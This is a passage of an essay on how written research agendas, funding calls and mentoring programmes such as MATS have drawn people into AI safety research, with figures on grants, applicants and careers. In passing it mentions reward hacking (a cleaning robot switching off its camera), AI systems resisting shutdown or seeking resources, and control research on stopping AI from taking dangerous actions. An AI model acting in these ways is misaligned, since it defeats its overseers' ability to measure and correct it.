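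The people closest to events gave most of the credit to the book and the conference. Bourgon wrote that the response to them had fuelled interest in AI safety and encouraged MIRI to speed up its plans. Soares called the conference the turning point, though he thought much of the momentum came from early meetings and blog discussions. The agenda may still have helped indirectly, since MIRI wrote it for the conference and some of the researchers there may have taken MIRI more seriously because of it.

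The clearest link between the agenda and MIRI's growth is a grant of $250,000 over three years specifically for work on the agenda. That is about $83,000 a year, or roughly 5% of the $1.58 million that MIRI raised in 2015. A written programme gives a funder something specific to fund, and salaries help people stay. But MIRI's summer fundraiser brought in far more, about $632,000, and allowed it to grow faster.

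MIRI's budget also limited hiring, so the number of hires can't fully show how many people the agenda attracted. In July 2015 MIRI could afford one more researcher, or possibly two, while keeping a year's expenses in reserve. Once the team had doubled, MIRI stopped actively looking for researchers for six months. Bourgon's review has no application figures to compare with those of 2013. If the agenda had persuaded 50 capable people to get in touch in those months, MIRI could have hired very few of them, so its list of new staff would look much the same.

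## Agendas written for machine-learning researchers

MIRI could hire very few people, and most of them first had to spend months studying unusual mathematics. Machine-learning researchers at universities and companies have salaries, colleagues and the skills to run experiments. An agenda aimed at them only has to persuade them that safety is worth some of their time and give them something to work on. They can also write one paper on safety and then return to their old subject, which makes it harder to say who counts as a recruit. Most of the evidence comes from public citations, grant applications and the names on new papers.

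### The 2015 priorities document and its grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, together with the open letter. The paper divided the computer science into four subjects that already had researchers. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was what people wanted. Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

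Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then extended the same subjects to much more capable AI. Under verification, they described essentially the Löbian obstacle without naming it. MIRI had left program verification out of its own agenda, but they started from it and presented MIRI's problem as an extension of it, so a researcher who proved programs correct could see how that work led to MIRI's problem.

They also asked readers to accept only that AI had a more than negligible chance of surpassing people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that this was enough to justify safety research, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

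Funding followed within months. FLI had $10 million from Musk to distribute, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that by August 2015 FLI had requested proposals on the same four subjects, as well as on law, economics, policy and summer schools for graduate students in AI. The $10 million was roughly ten times MIRI's annual budget, which GiveWell put at about $1 million. Some of it could go to problems from MIRI's agenda, because FLI's longer list for applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, drew partly on an Oxford workshop that analysed and extended that agenda.

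GiveWell called FLI's agenda "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". A broad agenda attracts more applicants, but it also lets them apply without changing their research. Someone who already worked on proving programs correct, for example, could apply for a grant to continue that work. Such applicants would increase the number of people in the field but perhaps do very little of the work its founders wanted.

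The open letter has a similar problem. Many prominent machine-learning researchers signed it, but GiveWell was unsure how many of them thought they were endorsing research on losing control of advanced AI, which was only one of the letter's many issues. GiveWell was worried either way, because either the signers meant to endorse that research and the danger deserved attention, or people well placed to examine the danger had signed without thinking much about it. Only the first possibility gives any reason to expect that the letter would recruit signers to work on the problem.

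### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its successor

Amodei and Steinhardt were advising GiveWell by 2015, and its overview includes research topics they suggested. One was to have algorithms learn values instead of having people write them in by hand. Another was to improve calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Both are ordinary machine-learning topics that require no mathematical logic.

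In June 2016 the two of them published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. It is close to the plain-English account that Amodei had asked for in October 2013. The paper has five problems, and a cleaning robot illustrates all of them:

- Negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
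- Reward hacking: a robot that gets a reward for seeing no mess should not switch off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn what to throw away and what to keep, although its owner has no time to judge every object.
- Safe exploration: it may try out new ways of mopping, but not with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

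Few of these are open problems in the strict sense, since people could argue at length about what counts as a side effect. But a researcher can simulate a robot in a small room, decide how to score it, and compare several methods within a month. This fits Steinhardt's view that people work on what they can evaluate.

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind built a set of simple grid games that test for several of the same failures. This supports Amodei's view that capable people can turn a plain description into experiments. It is weaker evidence of recruitment, because two members of the team, Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, had done work related to MIRI's the year before and needed no persuading.

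Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt followed in 2021 with "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which has four headings. Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks, and monitoring covers spotting dangerous behaviour and inspecting what a model is doing. Alignment covers getting models to pursue what people want, and systemic safety covers the setting in which people use AI, including the use of machine learning for cyber defence. Someone who defends image classifiers against attack fits under robustness without having any opinion about advanced AI, so a count of "ML safety" researchers will be much larger than a count of only those worried about losing control of AI. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written "Concrete Problems", so the people writing agendas for this audience were still a small group.

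### Citations and new authors

Citation counts are a weak measure of these papers' influence, because a citation shows only that an author mentioned a paper. Reinforcement-learning researchers had studied safe exploration for years before "Concrete Problems" appeared in 2016, so one who cited it in 2018 may have added a sentence to a paper they would have written anyway. Others cite a well-known agenda because reviewers expect it, and people often find the agenda after they have chosen a topic. Citation counts also miss anyone who read the paper, changed jobs and never published.

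New authors are a better measure. One could look for people with no earlier work on safety whose first safety paper is about a listed problem, and compare them with people who start on similar problems that the agenda left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 new authors a year started on each kind of problem before publication, and that 40 a year start on listed problems and 30 on unlisted ones afterwards. The field was growing anyway, so the agenda's apparent effect is

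(40 − 10) − (30 − 10) = 10 new authors a year

Even this comparison can be wrong. Suppose 5 of the 40 people working on listed problems would otherwise have chosen an unlisted one. Without the agenda, there would have been 35 newcomers in each group and still 70 in total. The agenda moved 5 people from one safety problem to another and recruited nobody, but subtracting 30 from 40 gives 10 recruits.

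When a field's label spreads to cover more kinds of work, people who haven't changed what they do can also appear in a search as newcomers to the field. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper about the term "mechanistic interpretability", quotes the researcher who introduced the term to distinguish his own work from other methods of around 2018. He thought that it had since become an umbrella term for a variety of other things.

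### Two hundred problems for beginners

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained neural network has learned by examining its internal parts. It is also the subject of the most thorough attempt to recruit people with a list. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2022) wrote mainly for people new to the field who wanted to know where to start. He graded the problems by difficulty:

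| Grade | Nanda's description |
|---|---|
| A | Good for a beginner, who might finish in a few days to two weeks after learning the basics |
| B | Approachable for a beginner, but likely to take at least several weeks |
| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps a two- or three-month intern project |
| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea of how to proceed |

For each category of problems, he gave his reasons for caring about it, practical advice and a list of resources. He had also written a guide to the basic skills, a glossary and a software library for running common experiments quickly. Beginners could get results on very small models, and in this subject a newcomer can learn from an experiment within hours that an idea is wrong. Steinhardt and Muehlhauser had wanted nearly all of this from an open-problems document.

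Nanda did not expect the list to be enough. He thought people could start research fairly easily, but that doing it well was hard to learn without a mentor, and he could mentor only a few people himself. He advised readers to write to researchers, especially junior ones, and to find at least an interested friend. He also promoted the list in person, telling an audience that his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* was "in part an ad" for it. Anyone who started afterwards may have responded to the talk, the software or Nanda himself.

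He chose concrete problems that he thought beginners could make progress on most easily. He accepted the narrowing that worries critics of such lists, and warned readers that many important but vaguer directions were missing.

### Who took the problems up

Jay Bailey had been reading through the 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability and wanted them all in one place, so he made a public tracker. He explained in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* that it would let people browse the problems, find collaborators and avoid duplicating each other's work. The tracker is also the best record of what strangers did with an AI safety agenda.

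Of the first 98 problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, 19 have existing work listed beside them, counting one whose links seem to be in the wrong column. About as many have a note from someone who was working on the problem or wanted to. That is a respectable response for a volunteer list that offered no money.

Most of the listed work is on the easier problems. Nanda gave 13 of the 98 problems a plain A, and 8 of those (62%) have work listed. Of the other 85, which include a few he graded as a range from A upwards, 11 do (13%). The seven beginner exercises on algorithms, such as getting a small model to sort a list and finding out how it does so, had the highest uptake. Five have work listed and a sixth has a volunteer. The three problems with a D in their grade have no work or volunteer listed.

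People evidently used the grades. Nanda meant the easy problems as practice, and a two-week exercise is more likely to get finished than an ambitious project, though Wentworth would see in these figures the drift towards easy work that he complained about. The figures would be discouraging only if people did one exercise and stopped. The spreadsheet doesn't show whether anyone who did an A problem later moved on to a C.

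The entries give some idea of who these people were. One person planned to use a problem for a project in a course run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, and another wanted one for a bachelor's thesis. A partial solution to one exercise was apparently the final project for a computer-science course at Yale, and some early work on another problem came from a hackathon. Each person already had a deadline set by someone else, and probably other people to work alongside, and needed a topic. The BlueDot student had clearly noticed AI safety already. The Yale student may not have, and could be a better example of what the agenda argument predicts, but we don't know where the idea for the project came from.

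Sometimes the person whose work is listed beside a problem was already in contact with Nanda. For example, the work listed beside a problem about how a model chooses between "he" and "she" is on a web page that seems to belong to Chris Mathwin, whom Nanda had thanked for feedback on the list's introduction.

One problem was to find out how a small model adds five-digit numbers. In October 2023 Philip Quirke posted an explanation, and the spreadsheet now directs readers to it. If Quirke got the problem from Nanda, the list worked as it should, but the spreadsheet doesn't show whether he did. Other entries are even less certain. One item is marked "related work", and another is a paper that "may tackle" the problem. The list therefore led people to solve at most 19 of these problems, unless they solved others and never reported it.

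A second version of the tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, covers the whole list, which has 339 entries despite the list's title. Only 12 entries have a sign-up, and the person who built this version made 5 of those sign-ups. Only one is among the last 200 entries. This version probably got less attention than the spreadsheet, since it lacks several of the spreadsheet's names, but its sign-ups still cluster near the top. Beginners seem to have started reading at problem 1.1 and stopped when they found something they liked, so the hundreds of later problems may have added little.

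### What became of the list

In July 2024, Nanda added a note to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list did not mention sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into many simpler features, which had become one of his main interests.

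At least five people put their names on the spreadsheet after that, the last in May 2025. One signed up in April 2025 to work on five-digit addition and subtraction, 18 months after Quirke's explanation of addition. These people may have only wanted practice, for which an old problem is fine. But any who hoped to contribute something new were choosing from a list its author no longer recommended, and there was no warning on the spreadsheet.

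Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *A List of 45 Mech Interp Project Ideas from Apollo Research* to replace an earlier list, partly because that list no longer reflected the frontier of the subject. A commenter agreed that the earlier list was "SO out of date" and said he took no offence, so he was presumably its author, Nanda.

The other comments fit the people argument's prediction that a fresh problem goes first to those who can already do the work and then to those they supervise. One of the 45 ideas was to look for features that point in opposite directions. A commenter who had already trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, with about 256,000 features, checked and found only 286 that had a nearly opposite partner. He could answer at once because he already had the model, the tools and a paper on the method. Another commenter expected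 a junior researcher under his supervision to test a related idea within a month or two.

A list by the researcher Richard Ngo had a similar history. In 2022 he proposed 26 alignment projects, most of them conceptual. *A Retrospective of Richard Ngo's 2022 List* (2026) reviews each one and finds that most of the empirical projects had been done, while most of the conceptual ones were still open. Nobody had written a proper account of why training might produce large-scale goals, which the reviewer considered perhaps the most valuable project. At least one of Ngo's questions already had a rich academic literature when he asked it. Laboratories had their own reasons to do the empirical work, so the completed projects are poor evidence that the list led anyone to them.

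By early 2025 Nanda was now publishing his list, *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, with an invitation to apply to the mentoring programme MATS, where he would supervise people writing papers. He shared it more widely because others might find it interesting, but its main readers would be people who hoped to work with him. Offering mentoring with the list fits what he had written in 2022 about how hard research is to learn alone.

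Nanda also leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explained that it had since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, the aim of much of the 2022 list, to problems that bear more directly on whether advanced AI turns out well. It called on other researchers to do the same. Such a call from a large laboratory influences readers more than a stranger's list would, because they may hope to work there.

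### A field writes its own agenda

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what scientists in older fields write. It is a review by twenty-nine people, published in a machine-learning journal. It sorts the problems into three groups: improving the concepts and tools behind the methods, applying the methods to particular goals, and handling problems that are social as well as technical. Nanda had wanted to guide a beginner through the next two weeks, whereas this review was meant to help the field decide what to prioritise.

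The list of authors is a small check on where established researchers come from. It includes Nanda, three people who had commented on his introduction in 2022 (Lee Sharkey, Arthur Conmy and Stephen Casper), and Max Tegmark, who helped to draft FLI's priorities document. No one who signed up with a full name on either version of the tracker is an author. This doesn't count heavily against the 2022 list, because two years is too short for most people to get from a beginner's exercise to co-writing such a paper. The check would be worth repeating around 2030.

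In a post that *Mechanistic?* cites, Nanda noted that many people who now used the term did not seem to identify with effective altruism, and wrote "I'm happy the field is growing outside of the EA bubble!" So interpretability attracted people from outside the circles where AI safety began. His list may have helped, but so may the software, the papers from large laboratories and the sudden fame of language models, since ChatGPT came out only weeks before the list.

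### Calls with money attached in 2025 and 2026

Funders now publish agendas on a larger scale than FLI did in 2015. Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals in technical AI safety in 2025. In July of that year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened a fund of more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025).

*Our priority research areas* set out the research AISI wanted to fund under two main questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they are trying to, and how to build systems that don't try. AISI was openly recruiting. The notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the research areas, and explained that the problem needed researchers from many fields who might never have considered it.

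AISI reported receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The successful projects come from 8 countries and cover fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from DSIT, the department that runs AISI. By then the fund had grown to £27 million. If all of it went to these 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each.

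None of these figures separates newcomers from people who were already in the field. The spread of institutions is encouraging, since it is hard to believe that all 466 had someone working on alignment before 2025. But a game theorist who applied could have been changing subject or could already have had a project that fitted one of AISI's research areas, and an economist among the winners could be new to AI or have written about it for ten years. AISI could check whether each applicant had published on alignment before, and we would learn more about recruitment from a table of the results than from the total of 800.

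AISI staff also helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets and better explain how their research would make AI safer. This resembles the help Steinhardt got from Yudkowsky's objections over the shutdown button. Only one applicant in eight received AISI's help, and no published agenda could have provided it.

### Separating the text from the money

Suppose a funder publishes a detailed agenda and offers £27 million for work on it, and 200 of the 800 applicants are new to the field (the 200 is an invented number). To know how many of them the agenda attracted, we need to know how many would have applied if the funder had offered the same money with a single paragraph of guidance. That number could be 190 or 50, and we couldn't work out which from the number of applications, because the agenda came with the money, a deadline, publicity and the government's name.

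Application numbers from different funding calls are hard to compare. *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that another AISI programme, which funds work on "systemic safety" (protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI), drew over 300 applications for 20 awards of up to £200,000. The Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million and drew more than 800 applications. The larger grants may explain the difference, but the two calls also covered different subjects and came out at different times, and interest in AI grew in between.

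OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project comes closer to separating the effect of funding from the effect of the agenda. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI gave £5.6 million and said its money did not influence how AISI chose projects. The money let AISI fund more of the proposals that had passed review. At £450,000 per project, about 12 more teams could start or continue paid work on alignment, with no change to the agenda. The agenda may have attracted those teams to AISI, but they would probably have left without the extra money.

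AISI also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000. In its notice, AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Researchers studying recruitment should ask almost the same question, but grant applicants have an obvious reason to answer that their work depends on the funding. Their answers are also about whether a project depends on a grant, not whether an agenda brought someone into AI safety. A researcher who would have done different safety work without the money can truthfully say that this project depended on it.

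A funder could cheaply test what an agenda adds by sending half of a large group of university departments a short notice with the funding amounts and deadline, and the other half the same notice with a full list of problems. If the second half produced more good applications from people with no earlier work on safety, the increase would be due to the list. Some departments would see both versions online, which would make the list's effect look smaller than it is. But a trial with a few hundred departments would still give better evidence than citation counts.

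## What surveys and training programmes show

Without a trial like that, researchers can ask people in AI safety how they entered the field and study the records of programmes that train newcomers. Most of this evidence comes from people who succeeded.

### What people remember

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing, or interested in doing, "longtermist priority work", meaning work to protect the long-term future, including AI safety. It asked them in several ways what had been important in their journey towards this work.

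This wording makes the effect of an agenda hard to detect. The question doesn't mention agendas, and someone who found MIRI's 2014 agenda through a link on LessWrong might reasonably credit MIRI, the website or the friend who sent the link. "Journey" also covers every step of recruitment. An agenda helps most with finding a first task, which may seem minor years later to someone who remembers the book that convinced them. Respondents can also call something important even if they would have entered the field without it.

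The survey also collected mainly success stories, which can badly skew its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people start because of an agenda and another 100 because of a friend in the field. The friends give advice and introductions, so five years later 40 of the second group are still working on AI safety, compared with 5 of the first. A survey of those 45 people would correctly find that 89% credit a friend, even though the agenda had started just as many people as friends had.

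People can misremember an agenda's influence on their career, either understating or overstating it. Those who have told the story of their career many times may remember one vivid conversation and forget the agenda that gave them a problem to work on. Others may remember an agenda as the start of research they were already doing, which is an easy mistake when the agenda cites their work.

Someone at Nonlinear, a small organisation in the effective altruism movement, interviewed AI safety researchers about their paths into the field. All had studied a scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. The interviewer warned that the sample was not random and that survivorship bias probably affected it. Without interviews with people who tried to enter the field and gave up, we can't tell whether these degrees helped anyone to stay or are just common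 among people who try.

In reply to Wentworth, someone from MATS ranked the routes by which applicants came to the programme, with personal recommendations first and safety student groups sixth. This ranking has an advantage over these surveys because it covers applicants, including those the programme later rejected. But a person may receive a recommendation to apply to MATS long after choosing the field.

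### What moves machine-learning researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. Gates raised the alignment problem and the concern that an AI might resist shutdown or seek resources because doing so helps with almost any goal, and asked whether the researchers were interested in alignment research. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*.

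That is a large effect for one conversation, but it is an effect on beliefs, and people can take a danger more seriously without changing their research. Gates also asked, in varying words, whether the interviewees would work on AI alignment research. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* warns that the answers don't measure sympathy for alignment research very well. A sympathetic researcher might say no because they like their job. Gates was also there to answer objections, as Yudkowsky was for Steinhardt, so the result is better evidence for talking to people than for sending them something to read.

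In a separate small pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2021 and showed them introductory texts on AI safety. The 28 participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each text. Gates reported that they preferred texts aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine-learning researchers.

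This supports Steinhardt's advice to MIRI and the approach that he, Amodei and their co-authors took in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Gates and Burns chose people at random, which makes their evidence more useful, since most studies of recruitment start with people who already care about AI safety. But the sample was only 28 people, those who agreed to take part were probably more curious than those who didn't, and liking a text may not lead someone to start a project.

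Many researchers had still not read such texts years later. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, even though "Concrete Problems" had been public for almost nine years. Agenda writers may therefore gain more readers by presenting their agendas in person at conferences than by improving the text.

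The same work also notes a lack of data on which safety arguments experts find most plausible. Some such data exists. In the comments under *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights*, the organisers of a series of research hackathons mentioned an in-depth survey of 70 people about, in effect, "what converted you", and offered to share the results privately.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

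Training programmes' records are more reliable than people's memories. MATS began with a pilot of about five people, all nominated from a course that BlueDot now runs. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and now co-directs MATS, described its growth in The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its *Summer 2026* cohort.

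The most detailed account of its admissions is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 statistical analyses. They have no named author and are not on MATS's own website, so they may be internal working papers. Some of the counts disagree. For example, the number of people who reached the last stage of selection in summer 2026 is 804 in one analysis and 1,059 in another. The table uses the figures in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

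| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage, applying to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In the early stages, MATS uses a language model to screen and score applications. Applicants who pass choose and rank "streams", each of which covers the research of one mentor or team. Each mentor or team then reviews and ranks its own applicants, using tests that vary by stream. Nanda, for instance, asks applicants to spend ten hours on an interpretability project and present what they find.

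According to *Stream–applicant matching*, 66 of the 108 people who accepted a place joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. So at least a fifth of those who accepted were willing to spend the summer on a stream outside their top three. They wanted to do AI safety research and were flexible about the topic, which suggests that the description of the stream they joined did not bring them into the field.

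### A small agenda with a mentor attached

A stream's description is a small research agenda, but a fellow also gets a mentor, colleagues, housing and money. In the autumn 2026 programme, the money was a stipend of $5,000 a month and a larger budget for computing. If the fellow then writes a good paper, nobody can tell how much the description contributed.

Fellows themselves give a lot of credit to the mentor. In MATS's retrospective on winter 2023–24, 38% of them called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. For a later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows reported how MATS had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* has the counts:

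- greater research or technical skill: 32
- a stronger CV: 30
- professional connections: 24
- a reference from their mentor: 21
- individual support from staff: 13
- other: 6

The written summary beside these counts ranks connections and CVs above skill, although skill was the most common single answer. The summary is right if CVs, connections and references are grouped together, since they make up 75 of the 126 answers. The project description wasn't a listed option, so at most the 6 "other" answers could have referred to it.

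MATS could learn more about the project descriptions by surveying people it turned away. In summer 2026, about 680 people reached the last stage but received no offer. Presumably they had read several descriptions and wanted to do at least one of the projects. Asking them a year later whether they had started one anyway would show what people do with a description when they get no mentor or funding. Some would hold back because a fellow was already doing the project, so MATS would also need to ask about projects that nobody took.

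### Whether talent is visible in advance

MATS's data suggest that it is hard for a programme to tell from an application who will do good work, which makes the people argument harder to act on.

*MATS fellow selection* reports that in three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted fairly well who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The applications as a whole explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts for which the analysis gives figures. Only people who got in were rated, and they had all done well on similar criteria, so any correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Even so, most of the variation in ratings among the people MATS chose came from something MATS couldn't see beforehand, or from differences in how mentors rate.

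Earlier involvement in AI safety was also a poor guide to which applicants a stream would rank. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted the kinds of safety activity each applicant had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. A randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a 52.5% chance of a higher count than a randomly chosen one whom no stream ranked, where guessing would give 50%.

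A test of judgement did better, with 64.6%. Applicants put AI risks in order of importance, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own. Streams ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth and 3.8% of the bottom fifth. An applicant could learn MATS's order by reading, so perhaps reading a few good agendas would help more than taking another course. But applicants score well by agreeing with MATS, which would be easier for people who already know the field's researchers. Steinhardt had a similar worry about how Yudkowsky judged people.

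Results from one small group suggest that supervised practice reveals ability that an application doesn't. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that a mentor with a separate selection process trained 14 people who had failed MATS's scoring stage. Of these, 57% ended up ranked, compared with 11% of 118 others whom MATS had let through despite low scores. The comparison isn't fair, because the mentor had chosen the 14 for training and did most of the ranking. But it still gives some reason to doubt that a programme can find everyone worth teaching before it teaches them.

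### Jobs after MATS

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 446 people had been through MATS and that 80% of them had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though he included some independent researchers who live on grants. MATS's website now gives a figure of 75% for everyone who finished before 2026.

However, MATS rejects about 19 in 20 applicants, and Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average. Many fellows would surely have found work in the field without MATS. The programme's counterfactual effect depends on how many rejected applicants found such work, but nobody has published that share. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a good comparison group, because at least one stream had ranked each of them and some missed out only because there was no room.

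In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak word, and former fellows who like MATS are more likely to fill in its surveys. As with AISI's grants, the answers are about a piece of work rather than a career.

### More applicants than places

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that MATS received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, which is growth of about 37% a year. In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) had put the rate at 70% and relayed a figure from BlueDot that its applications were multiplying by 4.7 every year. He later attributed BlueDot's growth to its marketing and didn't expect it to last.

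The field grows more slowly, by about 25% a year on the estimate Kidd used. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has roughly 620 full-time technical researchers. More than three times that many people applied to MATS for one summer the following year.

If a field of 620 researchers grows by 25% in a year, it adds 155 jobs. In 2026, MATS moved from two programmes a year to three. If each had 120 fellows and 80% of them found work in the field, they would need 288 jobs, almost twice as many as the field would add. This estimate leaves out policy jobs and vacancies created when people leave, and 620 may be an undercount. It still suggests that if MATS keeps growing, a smaller share of its fellows will find work in the field, unless the field begins to grow faster.

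Application counts also overstate how many people are waiting for a place. Kidd advised listeners to apply to other programmes as well, including ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering, and SPAR, which matches part-time researchers with mentors. The same person may therefore be counted as an applicant to all three. Most of those 2,203 people did not reach the stage where mentors consider them. If being ranked by a stream means that a mentor would have been happy to supervise the applicant, the shortage in summer 2026 was at most 63 places. The true shortage was probably larger, because a mentor with room for two people has little reason to rank a tenth.

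So by 2026 the field had enough people who wanted to start. An agenda that persuaded another 500 people to apply to MATS would mostly increase the number turned away. It would do more good if it reached a few people much better than the current applicants, or helped applicants do useful work without a place on the programme.

### Which researchers employers lack

Employers still told MATS that they struggled to hire. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS drew on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted technical researchers into three types:

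- **Connectors** link theoretical arguments about safety to experiments that people can run, and so start new lines of research.
- **Iterators** develop an existing line of research through experiments.
- **Amplifiers** manage people and projects so that a team can grow.

The safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted iterators most, followed by amplifiers, according to yams and colleagues. Kidd later said of connectors that "No one is hiring these people", though he did not mean that they were useless. Good connectors are already well known and probably lead organisations, and few organisations want to employ someone else to have the ideas.

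The field's mentors had a similar view of their trainees, judging far more of them able to carry out a plan than to set one. In the winter 2023–24 retrospective, mentors thought 77% of the fellows they assessed could write a paper for a top conference within a year, 41% could get an offer from a safety team, and only 16% could found a new safety organisation.

John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS at the end of 2025, with 23 interviews. Employers still preferred iterators, but wanted ones who needed very little supervision. The scarcest people were senior researchers able to mentor others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so even organisations with money to spend turn promising people away. As an example of the strain, Kidd mentioned someone on Anthropic's alignment team with 18 direct reports.

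This makes hiring depend heavily on personal knowledge. An employer who lacks the resources to train someone wants to hear from a trusted colleague who has worked with them, and Teichman found that such references counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A stranger who solves a problem from a public list can show an employer the result. But the employer will still want to know how much help the stranger had and what they are like to work with, and solving a listed problem doesn't give the stranger a reference who can answer those questions.

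MATS has an interest in these conclusions, since it provides the references that employers told it they wanted. Its own figures also make the point about mentors less simple. For its Summer 2025 programme, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 served. If half of the other 58 could have supervised one fellow each, the programme could have taken 29 more, though perhaps most of the 58 weren't good enough or had plans that MATS didn't want to support.

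Kidd has instead attributed the limit on growth to the small number of strong founders, field-builders, and grantmakers. These explanations are compatible, since a founder with an idea creates jobs for iterators and a grantmaker funds them, but someone senior still has to supervise the work.

The shortage of connectors makes a written agenda more valuable, because iterators work on research plans set by someone else, and one connector's published plan can guide far more of them than a single organisation can employ. Teichman thought that a programme might do more for the field by producing one person who sets agendas than several who work on existing ones. This is only true if other people learn about the agenda and can follow it. Employers' insistence on supervision suggests that many juniors can't follow one alone.

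Reading is least useful as preparation for policy work. Employers told Teichman that many technically strong candidates don't understand how governments make decisions, and that much of this knowledge comes only from working inside one. A list of research questions, such as the one MIRI published in 2025, could show a civil servant where their experience is useful, but it would be much less help to a programmer who has never dealt with a legislature.

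### AI systems that do the iterating

Teams at some of the leading AI companies told Teichman that AI had "completely changed" their way of working within three years. They were starting to have AI agents build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted bad designs, and someone had to rewrite the software. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with good research taste who could direct AI systems.

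Most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the daily experimenting. But Kidd expected amplifiers to be the most wanted within a year or two, because managing people and AI agents would become the bottleneck. He also thought young people could get ahead because they were used to the newest tools and their older colleagues were not. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, MATS replied that nobody had expressly checked, but that the predictions seemed directionally correct.

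If the employers are right, lists of easy problems will recruit fewer people in future. Organisations now expect to give AI agents the kind of work that took a beginner two weeks in 2022. A beginner may still learn from doing it, but it will be weaker proof of ability, and the result will be less useful to the field.

Kidd gave a different reason to write research plans down. He said that much of the field's effort goes towards building AI systems that are safe and capable enough to speed up alignment research. For that to work, people must have a range of research directions ready for AI assistants, or for humans managing teams of them, to develop. An agenda written for this purpose could be useful even if it persuaded nobody to change career.

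## What studies of other sciences show

MATS is only a few years old, so its records can't show how a field grows over decades, but older sciences have longer records. Mathematicians have published lists of problems since at least 1900, and economists have measured what happens when scientists get targeted grants, flee abroad, lose their professors or die. None of these economists set out to study research agendas, and most of the people they followed were already scientists or training to become scientists.

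### The lists that Muehlhauser admired

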